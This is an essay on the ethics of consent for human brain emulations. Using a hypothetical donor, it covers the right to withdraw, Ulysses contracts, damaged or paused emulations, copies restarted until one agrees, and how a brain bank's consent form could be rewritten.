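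Nobody could have told Ruth what being an emulation is like, so she could hardly have known how much risk she was accepting, except perhaps in Experiment A after long testing on other emulations. If the laboratory gives the emulation a way to object and the emulation uses it, that is another reason the directive does not authorize the experiment.

The researchers should stop when the emulation says "no", even though a model with no feelings could also produce that word. Ignoring a real refusal would be a much worse mistake than obeying one with no feeling behind it.

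### The right to withdraw

Research volunteers used to have a narrower right to withdraw. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, let a subject end an experiment if he had reached a state where continuing "seems to him impossible". *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this with the later view that the right is unconditional.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires researchers to tell participants that they may stop "at any time without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are otherwise entitled. Without that assurance, a hospital patient might fear that quitting would end her ordinary care. An emulation could lose the computer it runs on, and its agreement is not voluntary if the laboratory switches off every emulation that refuses.

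Schaefer and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, found surprisingly little written in defence of a right that nearly every guideline recognises. They argue that the right supports public trust in research and protects participants, who know less than the researchers, can't hedge against a bad outcome, face inherent uncertainty and may suffer an unwelcome invasion of their bodies. Most of these reasons are stronger for an emulation. It has no body to invade, but changing its working memory is at least as intimate as inserting a needle, and the researchers may be able to inspect parts of its mind that it can't inspect itself.

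Ruth could promise in her consent form that the emulation will never withdraw. US rules weigh against such a clause. Consent may not contain exculpatory language through which participants are "made to waive or appear to waive" their legal rights, or which releases researchers from liability for negligence. *Waiving legal rights in research* (Resnik and Parasidis, 2013) notes that the ban covers both oral and written consent.

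Regulators have disagreed about how far the ban extends. OPRR's *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996), a letter from the federal office that then oversaw research with people, lists as forbidden a sentence in which a donor relinquishes "all right, title, and interest" in her samples. HHS's 2011 draft *Guidance on Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent* lists an almost identical sentence as acceptable. Under the draft, the ban covers only waivers that free researchers from blame, fault or negligence, so a donor may give up her property rights in a blood sample but not her right to sue over an injury.

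The draft doesn't cover withdrawal. But researchers must tell participants that they can stop, so a form that also made them promise not to stop would contradict itself. The draft's distinction also helps in Ruth's case. She can give up her claim to the brain and the file, but a promise that the emulation won't withdraw would protect the researchers from a complaint by the emulation they might injure.

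In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Chwang argues that people may sometimes waive the right to withdraw. He thinks we should presume people can give up their rights, and that the usual paternalistic reasons for stopping them fail. He also rejects the arguments that research is an exception because a waiver might be exploitative, because research involves intimate access to the body, or because of irreversibility. He may be correct about a competent volunteer who agrees to finish one short procedure, but this doesn't help the laboratory much. If the emulation is somebody else, the right was never Ruth's to waive, and if it is Ruth, she would have given up her right to stop for as long as the laboratory chose to run her.

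Withdrawal can still have practical limits. In infection challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that someone who leaves early may endanger herself or others. That risk could justify isolating her until she recovers, but not infecting her again. Likewise, if the emulation asks to stop twenty minutes into Experiment A, the researchers may need a little time to restore the original setting safely, but they must not use that time to finish their measurements.

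### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry offers the best case for letting people overrule their own later refusals. In a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, a patient consents in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse during a future crisis. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begs to be released.

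Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder knows that her manic episodes begin with sleepless nights and reckless spending. While she is well, she and her clinicians write and sign a document listing these signs and the treatment she wants. When the signs return, the clinicians may admit her to hospital even if she objects. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that this document differs from an ordinary psychiatric directive because she can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The Netherlands has explicit legislation on these documents, but Germany does not.

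Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder who responded to a survey by the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, and 89% of the supporters mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among the 65 people who rejected them, 40% thought their views when unwell were valid too.

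The sample was far from representative. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. But 62% of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health, so many of them knew what they were asking for.

That experience is a large part of the justification. The patient has been through earlier episodes, knows how they affect her judgment, and asks for treatment meant to help her. When the episode ends, she can reconsider the arrangement. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* also argues that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who is just competent enough to refuse may still be less competent than she was when she signed. This is a reason to give the earlier decision some weight, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because most people have had days when they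 thought more clearly than they do today.

Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) take a stricter view in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. Some of these patients ask for compulsory admission because they fear acting on suicidal impulses later. But they are generally competent to make decisions, and the benefits of keeping them in hospital are uncertain. Lundahl and colleagues conclude that a patient's earlier request can't justify compulsory care when her incapacity or the benefit is seriously in doubt.

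Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a research case from 1982. A patient known as J.S. agreed to take an experimental medication but refused it when he became ill. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the researchers withdrew him. Once J.S. was back on his antipsychotic medication, he begged for another chance. The decision had denied him something he wanted, but he could still ask to try again, and nobody could be sure the experimental drug would have helped him.

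Contract law normally enforces commitments that people regret, but courts have similarly hesitated to enforce those on matters of great personal significance, according to *Binding Future Selves* (2014). One of its examples is the Massachusetts case *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, in which a husband had signed fertility clinic forms letting his wife use their frozen embryos if they separated. The court refused to enforce the agreement because doing so would have made him a parent against his will.

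An emulation's refusal doesn't much resemble a manic episode. Ruth has never been an emulation, so she can't know from experience that being one would distort her judgment, yet the laboratory would be asking her to define disagreement with her form as a symptom. The emulation may refuse because it has learned something she didn't know, perhaps that having someone adjust its memory is frightening. There is also no recovery to wait for, and the enhancement experiments are meant to produce knowledge, not to treat an illness.

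A much more modest Ulysses contract could make sense. Ruth might expect to wake up terrified and write, "If I ask you to delete me in the first hour, calm me down and ask again the next day." Her fear is plausible, and the short delay is meant to protect the emulation from a decision it couldn't take back. If waiting a day would be agonising, the laboratory could pause the emulation while it looks for a way to help. The instruction would not allow anyone to run an experiment in the meantime.

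### An emulation too damaged to decide

Some emulations may be unable to answer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that early scans might be flawed and produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". According to the same article, volunteering for a scan that destroys the brain would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The scan could fail by producing an emulation that wakes up confused and in pain and has to live with the result, even if the volunteer thought of failure only as not waking up.

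This case is the closest to dementia, and Ruth's earlier words count mainly as evidence of her wishes. If she wrote that she would accept a risky repair but would rather be switched off than live in constant confusion, an independent guardian should take that seriously. The guardian could approve a repair that is likely to help, as parents can for a sick child. In principle, her words could also permit research that doesn't help the emulation, if she foresaw this kind of damage and the study carried minimal risk. But they could do so only if the emulation is Ruth, which the laboratory can't show.

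Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. If we applied it to a damaged human emulation, we would ask what doctors owe a patient with the same injury. They would treat her pain and try to restore her ability to communicate, but they wouldn't enrol her in a study of how to improve normal memory.

The laboratory might want to set the damaged emulation aside and start a better version. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether this would be permissible, and that researchers may be ethically forbidden to switch the first one off. Pausing it seems easier to defend than deleting it, because it might still be repaired. But the better version would be a separate individual, and its good health would not make up for what happened to the first. It could give excellent advice about what Ruth would have wanted,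 since it shares her memories and values, but that advice would be further evidence of the damaged emulation's wishes and not that emulation's consent.

### Paused before anyone asks

Suppose the emulation works perfectly, but the researchers pause it after ten seconds. They alter its working memory during the pause, run it through an hour of tests and then reverse the change. They never ask what it wants. They argue that it couldn't answer when they made the change, so they relied on Ruth's form.

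Ruth's words do not count as permission here, because the researchers caused the incapacity and could end it by pressing a button. A surgeon may not sedate a competent patient and then consult an old document because he is unconscious. Ruth's words might still be evidence about whether she would have minded the pause itself.

Researchers can't use urgency as an excuse either. A patient in a coma may get worse while doctors wait, but a paused emulation doesn't experience the delay and won't deteriorate if the file is secure. Pausing can still harm it, because its friends grow old and the world changes. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether an emulation might be stored indefinitely, and the article also raises the question of whether emulations have a right to live in real time. An indefinite pause is therefore a decision about the emulation's life, which gives researchers another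 reason to ask the emulation before pausing it.

US rules let a committee waive consent for some studies, but only if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and the research couldn't practicably be done without it. Experiment A would not qualify, because the researchers could have asked the emulation before they paused it.

### Ten copies and one yes

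In another laboratory, the researchers do ask, and the emulation refuses. They switch it off, start a fresh copy from the original file and ask again. Nine copies refuse and the tenth agrees.

If each copy had an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of ten agreed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 44 copies, it would be 99%. Identical copies in identical conditions might all give the same answer, so a determined laboratory would vary the wording, the interviewer or the mood of Ruth's emulation to search for conditions in which it gives in.

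This differs from ordinary recruitment, which the laboratory could cite in its defence because nobody thinks nine people's refusals to join a study invalidate a tenth person's acceptance. People who decline a study go home and carry on with their lives, whereas the laboratory switched off the nine copies because they declined, which is about as severe a penalty as it could impose. Recruiters are also looking for somebody whose values fit the study, but all ten copies woke up with the same values.

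The tenth copy might still be able to consent for itself. Its consent would be valid only if it knew that the other nine had refused, what reasons they gave and what happened to them, because a reasonable person would want to know this before deciding. It would also have to be safe if it refused. Even then, its consent would not excuse what the laboratory did to the other nine.

Ruth's form doesn't justify the procedure. It shows that she once expected to agree, but nine refusals by emulations that understood their situation are better evidence of what another copy would accept. US rules contain a useful precedent for treating the first refusal as final. If someone has refused broad consent for the use of identifiable data or samples, a committee may not later waive consent for that use. Similarly, a laboratory should not be able to get around a refusal by starting another copy.

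### Approval after an edit

Experiment B can produce approval more directly. Suppose the emulation objects to having its boredom reduced, the researchers reduce it anyway, and the edited emulation thanks them calmly, articulately and with apparent sincerity.

The laboratory could cite the small body of research, mentioned by Gergel and colleagues, in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. But a patient who recovers from mania usually returns to views she held before the episode. If the emulation approves only because of an edit it rejected, its approval shows that the edit worked but not that the researchers were right to make it.

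Ruth's words are evidence of whether the change suits her values, but they don't give the researchers permission here, because the emulation was competent and refused.

The edited emulation's opinion matters to what happens next. If it wants to keep its new temperament and still understands what it has lost, changing it back by force would repeat the original wrong. The researchers shouldn't start the unedited version from a backup to settle the matter, since they would then have two emulations that disagree.

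It would be much better to plan for this before the edit. If Experiment B were first made reversible, an emulation that wanted to try it could ask for a trial period of perhaps thirty days, after which the researchers must restore the old setting, whatever the emulation says by then. It could make a final decision once the old setting was back. This is a more convincing Ulysses contract than Ruth's because its author is already an emulation and foresees that the edit will cause the distortion, and because the arrangement is temporary.

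### "Lena"

In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), written as an encyclopedia article, a researcher named Miguel Acevedo agrees to one of the first successful brain scans. He survives the scan and at first controls who may copy the result. Later, people share it without his permission, courts decide that he has no right to control its use, and he comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life. He wants every copy deleted, but laboratories and companies keep using them long after his death.

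The copies don't share his regret, because the scan was made before he had it. Each one wakes up as the enthusiastic young volunteer. The people who run them have found that the copies work best when told a particular false date, early enough in the history of emulation for the work to seem exciting. A copy that agrees to a task does so sincerely, but its agreement depends on a lie about its situation.

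The title of qntm's story "Lena" alludes to a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image. *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion, links to qntm's follow-up essay, "'Lena' isn't about uploading". The person who posted the link thought earlier readers had paid too little attention to the story's commentary on the present. The story is still a useful thought experiment about emulation because it shows how asking for consent can fail, since a laboratory could ask every new copy of Acevedo and be told yes each time.

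US rules require researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. For a copy of Acevedo, the most significant findings are what happened to earlier copies and the fact that Acevedo, the man it remembers being, changed his mind. His regret is evidence the copy should have, but it doesn't settle the matter if the copy hears everything and still wants to take part. Ruth is dead and can't change her mind, but earlier emulations of her might have changed theirs, and a new one should be able to read what they said.

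Acevedo also shows why withdrawal has to work before the file spreads. Stem cell researchers face a similar problem because cell lines can multiply indefinitely and be shipped around the world. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) examines how a donor's right to withdraw could apply to these lines. A cell donor who can't withdraw mainly loses control over her tissue. If an emulation withdraws in one laboratory while copies run in twenty others, each copy may have the same objection and no one to tell about it.

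### How to ask

Research on children offers a model for seeking consent from someone who was enrolled by another person. Parents can consent to storing a child's data, and *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* describes how researchers should contact participants again when they reach adulthood and let them withdraw their data. A competent emulation is in the same position as these new adults as soon as it understands where it is. Because researchers can't retrieve data they have already shared, the laboratory should ask for the emulation's consent before sending the scan to anyone else.

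A workable procedure could have six steps:

1. **Start one emulation in a neutral state.** Engineers have to choose some settings, so they should fix them in advance to match the donor's normal condition as closely as possible. Nobody should adjust its mood, fear or trust to make agreement likelier. An outside observer should keep a record of every setting.
2. **Explain the situation truthfully.** The emulation needs to know the date, that the donor has died, that it is an emulation and may not be the donor, and who controls its computer. It should hear about the proposed experiment, the alternatives and the results of earlier ones. It may read Ruth's form, but the researchers should tell it that the form doesn't oblige it to agree.
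3. **Check its capacity.** Someone independent of the laboratory should ask it to explain the experiment and its reasons in its own words. If it is confused, the researchers should treat the confusion and ask later.
4. **Allow time and independent advice.** It should have a private way to reach an adviser whom the laboratory neither chooses nor pays, and be able to contact relatives who are willing to talk. Running it 100 times faster would give it more than three months of thinking in a day, but its lawyer would still have only the day.
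5. **Ask about each experiment separately.** Agreement to Experiment A doesn't cover B. The researchers should ask again before each new stage, as in dynamic consent, and give the emulation a way to stop that the experiment can't disable.
6. **Honour a refusal.** The emulation shouldn't have to give a reason. The researchers should not start another copy to get a different answer, and should not keep asking until it gives in.

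US rules require researchers to give people enough opportunity to consider a study and to minimise "coercion or undue influence". Minimising either is difficult with an emulation, even if everyone is kind, because the emulation knows that the people asking for its consent can switch it off. Before starting the emulation, the laboratory should therefore settle what happens after a refusal and give the decision to someone else.

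An emulation that refuses should be able to go on running at a tolerable speed, with company and something to do. It might prefer to pause for a period it chooses, or to move to a computer that another organisation controls. If it asks for deletion, the guardian should make sure that the request is lasting and isn't caused by distress the laboratory could relieve. All this costs money, possibly for decades, so the laboratory should put the funds in an independent trust before it starts an emulation. If it can't afford to support an emulation that refuses, it shouldn't start one, even to ask for consent.

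## What the donor would have to be told

A laboratory that plans to ask the emulation for consent still has a lot to explain to Ruth, because she decides whether the emulation will exist. Her wishes may also be the best guide to what should happen if the emulation wakes up too damaged to answer. The one sentence she signed contained almost no information about any of this.

### How much a donor should hear

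Courts have used three standards to decide how much a doctor must tell a patient. Under the professional standard, the doctor must tell her what competent doctors usually tell patients in her situation. Under the reasonable-person standard, he must tell her what a reasonable person in her position would want to know. Under the subjective standard, he must tell her what she herself would want to know, so a violinist should hear about a small risk to her left hand that another patient might not care about.

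The professional standard doesn't help with emulation, because no profession has a usual way of explaining it. A brain bank that told Ruth only what other banks tell their donors would not mention emulation. The reasonable-person standard, which US research rules adopt, sets a better minimum, since most people would want to know if a project might create someone who remembers being them. But reasonable people will disagree about much of the rest. Hearing that the emulation could run for centuries might delight one donor and lead another to refuse.

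A bank can find out most of what matters to Ruth by asking her, so the usual objection to the subjective standard, that doctors can't read minds, has less force here. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), about a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her of a danger in giving birth, the UK Supreme Court combined the two approaches. Doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if they should realise that this patient would. A brain bank could likewise give every donor the same written list and then ask about their own concerns. If Ruth were claustrophobic, she would need to be told that the emulation might have no body.

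### What ordinary forms leave out

US rules require some consent forms to cover more than the risks and the period of storage. According to Bradley University's *General Requirements of Informed Consent*, researchers may have to state whether they could use samples for commercial profit, whether the donor would share in that profit, and whether the work could include sequencing the donor's whole genome. The sequencing requirement is a useful precedent because researchers needn't list most laboratory techniques but must disclose this one, presumably because it reveals so much. Starting an emulation could reveal far more and could also create a person.

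Consent forms are often weakest on the points that would matter most to Ruth. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (Anek, Dukaew and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 forms from international multicentre trials that the ethics committee at Chiang Mai University in Thailand approved between 2019 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each form for 15 elements drawn from US rules and international guidelines. Most elements appeared in over 90% of the forms, and 53 forms gave complete information about storage. But 35 did not properly explain that under broad consent, nobody will tell donors about the particular studies that use their samples, and 28 did not properly explain whether donors would share in any profits.

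Anek and colleagues report results for each element but don't say how many forms met every requirement. Since 35 forms fell short on a single element, at most 19 can have met them all. The explanation of broad consent took up 0.6% of the text on average, or about 13 words in a form of average length. The English versions required an American reading level of nearly tenth grade, above the usual recommendation of sixth to eighth.

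These forms came from one university's files, and nobody interviewed the people who signed them, so the study can't show what participants understood. Still, a committee had approved every form, and the missing fact was fairly easy to state, while emulation would be much harder to explain.

### The brain and the odds of success

Ruth should hear that the scan will destroy her brain and may leave no tissue for a final diagnosis, which is one reason people join brain banks. The team may also want to treat her while she is alive, for example with an anticoagulant to prevent clots from blocking the preservative. This would slightly increase her risk of bleeding and might do nothing for her illness.

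Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 US physicians online in October 2025. Of these, 70.7% thought doctors should be allowed to prescribe an anticoagulant to a dying patient who wanted preservation. Fewer (44.3%) thought it should be legal to start the preservation procedure before the heart stops in a patient who has chosen an assisted death and is already unconscious, and 28.8% disagreed. As far as the researchers know, no country permits this.

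Physicians in the survey also considered a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with images and biopsies showing intact structure down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, such that revival might someday be possible.

A bank should not present the 25.5% figure as Ruth's chance of waking up, because the survey question assumed excellent preservation and asked only whether enough information survived, not whether anyone would ever use it. If Ruth accepted that figure, and thought the team had a 50% chance of reaching her in time and that there was a 50% chance somebody would later build a working emulator, her overall chance would be 0.255 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The bank should also tell her that the figure came from physicians,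 who are mostly not experts on memory, and that one of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation.

Neuroscientists are somewhat more optimistic, though they disagree sharply. The same three researchers surveyed 312 of them in 2024 (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *What are memories made of?*, 2025). The median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved animal brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand. So Ruth may also have to decide whether to have her brain activity recorded while she is alive. Recordings might improve the result, but detailed ones would probably require surgery.

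Survey respondents were asked how likely it was that anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, and their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Ruth would learn more from hearing about both clusters than from the median of 41%. The sample may also be unusual, since only 12.1% of the invited memory specialists and 7.3% of the other invited neuroscientists responded.

Experiments can't yet narrow this range much. Roundworms that learned a behaviour before freezing still showed it after revival, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, but a roundworm has about 300 neurons and no independent team has replicated the result. Short-term memory is less likely than long-term memory to survive preservation, as *Structural brain preservation* explains, so the emulation might not remember Ruth's last minutes. If she changed her mind about the project during those minutes,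 the emulation might not know unless somebody had written it down.

### What the emulation might go through

Ruth should hear that experts disagree about whether a computer model can feel anything, since a donor may well assume it can't. She should also hear that no existing test can settle the question, and that a conscious emulation could be frightened or in pain. In the Live Science article, Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. A donor could ask for similar measures, but they would not protect the emulation from loneliness or dread.

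Ruth also needs to know that the project could partly succeed. The emulation might recognise her daughter but be unable to form a sentence. If nobody mentions this, she will probably not think to write down whether she would want a damaged emulation repaired, paused or switched off.

The donor would need concrete examples of copying and running speed, because nothing in ordinary life resembles them. If a technician left the emulation running at 100 times normal speed from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, it would live through more than eight months alone. Sandberg also describes "partial deaths," in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing its memories of whatever happened since the backup. A laboratory could present backups to a donor as a safety feature, and they do protect most of the emulation's memories. But restoring the emulation doesn't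 undo any pain it felt beforehand, and a researcher who relies on backups may be more willing to take risks.

The bank should explain edits to personality and values separately. People who hope to wake up as an emulation presumably expect to wake up as themselves, with the same loyalties and dislikes. Ruth might agree to a treatment for "distress" without realising that the same change could make the emulation less curious, or less bothered when somebody treats it badly. When the bank describes the suffering an edit might relieve, it should also describe what the emulation might stop caring about.

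### Who controls the scan

Someone who can run or read the scan may learn Ruth's secrets and those of everyone who confided in her. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, discuss how to choose the first person to emulate and suggest that researchers consider extending informed consent to the donor's close relations. Giving every relative a veto would go too far, since people may write candid memoirs without their relatives' permission. But Ruth's daughter should know about the plan, and Ruth should know that she is giving up other people's privacy as well as her own.

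Ruth should also hear whether anyone may sell access to the scan or make money from the emulation's work. She might not mind a company profiting from a drug it developed with a map of her cortex, but still object if it rented out somebody with her memories. Offering her estate a share of the profits would not answer that objection, because the emulation would be doing the work.

The brain bank that makes these promises may not last. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. The bank should therefore tell Ruth who would get her scan if it closed or merged, and whether the new holder would have to respect her choices. If the bank can't find a successor that will respect them, it could delete an unused scan but not a running emulation, which is another reason to keep the money for the emulation's support in an independent trust.

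The bank may have to keep the scan for a long time. In the survey of neuroscientists, the median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, when everyone who had met Ruth would be dead. US privacy rules allow a research authorization with no end date, as Rothstein and colleagues point out. Under the new European Health Data Space rules, a permit to use electronic health data lasts at most ten years, though the user can request ten more. Ruth could choose an end date for the unused scan, but setting one for a running emulation would amount to scheduling its death.

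Ruth should learn who would have the power to stop a study that went wrong, and whether that person or office is independent of the laboratory. She might otherwise assume that her daughter could stop it. Over a century, it makes more sense to name an office than a relative.

The bank should tell Ruth that some risks are beyond anyone's control, and it shouldn't promise protection it can't give. If somebody stole or published her scan, the bank could never be sure of recovering every copy. Feygin and colleagues compare uploading with the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not withdraw their sequences from the public database. Future legislators could also change who may run the emulation. A donor who finds these risks unacceptable should refuse to be scanned at all.

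### Risks that nobody can describe

Even a thorough bank could not list every risk. Feygin and colleagues accept this and recommend a long period of training in which applicants learn about the procedure and can drop out. They would also require volunteers to show they understand the consent form. The training would give Ruth time to think of questions the bank hadn't considered, but it wouldn't reveal dangers that no one has discovered.

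Unknown risks don't automatically invalidate consent. The first people to take a new drug can't learn all its side effects beforehand, but they do know that the first dose is small and that doctors will watch for trouble. A laboratory could give Ruth similar limits. For example, it might promise to run the first emulation for ten minutes at normal speed, then have an independent team decide whether to continue. That would tell her much more than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", because she would have some idea of how long an unknown risk could go unchecked.

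A deeper problem arises if Ruth knows the facts but can't imagine the experience they describe. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some major choices in the usual way, which is to imagine how each option would turn out, judge how good that would be for them, and weigh that by how likely it is. This method fails when a person can't know what an experience is like without having it, as someone who has never seen colour can't know what red looks like. It also fails when the experience would change what she values, because she then has to decide whether her present or her future preferences should count.

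Paul thinks a childless woman can't know what it will be like to have her own child, and that she may care about different things once she has one. She can't rationally choose parenthood by predicting how satisfying it will be, though she might choose it to discover what it is like.

Waking up as an emulation would presumably be at least as unfamiliar as parenthood, and Experiment B is meant to change what the emulation cares about. So if Paul is right, Ruth can't rationally agree on the grounds that she would enjoy the result.

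However, people validly consent to parenthood and to major surgery. A patient with cancer may agree to have her larynx removed without being able to imagine life afterwards, and nobody thinks the surgeon has assaulted her. She knows what the surgeon will do, why, and roughly what she will lose. Paul's argument is about rational choice, and a person's consent can be valid even if her reasons don't meet Paul's standard of rationality. Ruth's inability to imagine being an emulation therefore does not invalidate her consent to the scan.

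The comparison is less helpful after that. A surgical patient can talk to people who have had the operation, but before the first emulation Ruth has nobody to ask. The patient will also make her own decisions once she recovers. And a woman who chooses to become a parent accepts parenthood for herself, but her choice doesn't settle what her child will have to put up with.

### How a film can change the answer

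People's wishes about an unfamiliar state can depend on how it is presented to them. Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018), in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, tested this with 278 healthy women aged 19 to 89 in and around Bonn. They asked 185 to imagine having advanced dementia and the other 93 to imagine being physically frail but mentally unaffected. Each woman then rated, from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly), whether she would want life-sustaining treatment in five emergencies. Those imagining dementia were about a third of a standard deviation less willing to accept treatment.

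The women in the dementia group then watched one of two six-and-a-half-minute films, both taken from the same documentary about a woman with dementia. One film concentrated on what she could no longer do, with relatives describing her losses, and the other showed her doing things she could still manage. When the women rated the five emergencies again, those who had seen the second film were more willing to accept treatment, by 0.45 of a standard deviation.

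The films made a significant difference for only two treatments, antibiotics for pneumonia and surgery for an aneurysm, both of which could lead to a full recovery. They made none for a feeding tube, chemotherapy or artificial nutrition after a stroke. The participants rated hypothetical treatments rather than signing directives, and Volhard and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasted. But a few minutes of film about one patient changed some of the answers, and both films used real scenes from her life.

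A brain bank could influence Ruth in the same way without telling her anything false. If she read only Hayworth's story about the patient who wakes in a robotic body, she might agree to much more than if she read only "Lena". The bank should show her both and ask her again a few weeks later. If her answers depend on which story she read last, they are poor evidence of what she would want.

### Ruth's form, rewritten

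Ruth could replace her one sentence with five separate choices. The last column of the table marks clauses that a laboratory might want to add but that would be invalid no matter what it told the donor.

| Act | What Ruth could choose | Invalid whatever she is told |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | "After my death, the bank may / may not scan my brain, which will destroy it. It may / may not share the scan with other laboratories. Researchers may / may not use it for models too limited to have a mind." | None. |
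| Starting | "A laboratory may / may not start an emulation of my whole brain. If it may, this must be to give the emulation a life / may also be to ask it to join research. No more than ___ may run at once." | "The emulation will belong to the laboratory." |
| Experiment A | "Researchers may / may not ask the emulation to try an hour of increased working memory." | "If the emulation refuses, my agreement will count instead." |
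| Experiment B | "Researchers may / may not offer the emulation a change in how it feels about repetitive work, with a reversible trial first." | "Researchers may make the change without asking, if the emulation approves afterwards." |
| Experiment C | "Researchers may / may not ask the emulation about starting copies with different settings. Every copy must be able to refuse further tests and keep running." | "Researchers may delete the copies that perform worst." |

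The row for scanning has no invalid clause because Ruth can give up her own claims once she knows what the scan might reveal and who might see it.

If Ruth consents to the experiments, researchers may raise the subject with the emulation, but they may not go ahead on her consent alone. Her refusal has more force, because she can make it a condition of donating her brain, and a laboratory that accepts the scan accepts the condition. The laboratory should then not propose the experiments, but a competent emulation should still be able to ask for them.

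Better disclosure can't fix the other clauses, because in each one Ruth agrees to give up something that only the emulation or its copies could give up.

A separate page should record what Ruth would want for an emulation too damaged to decide. The bank should label these answers as wishes and leave room on every page for her reasons, which may help a guardian with a case she didn't foresee. If she leaves a choice blank, the bank should treat it as a no. The bank should go through the form with her again every few years and keep a copy of whatever it told or showed her each time, so that anyone who opens the file in 2125 can see what she agreed to.
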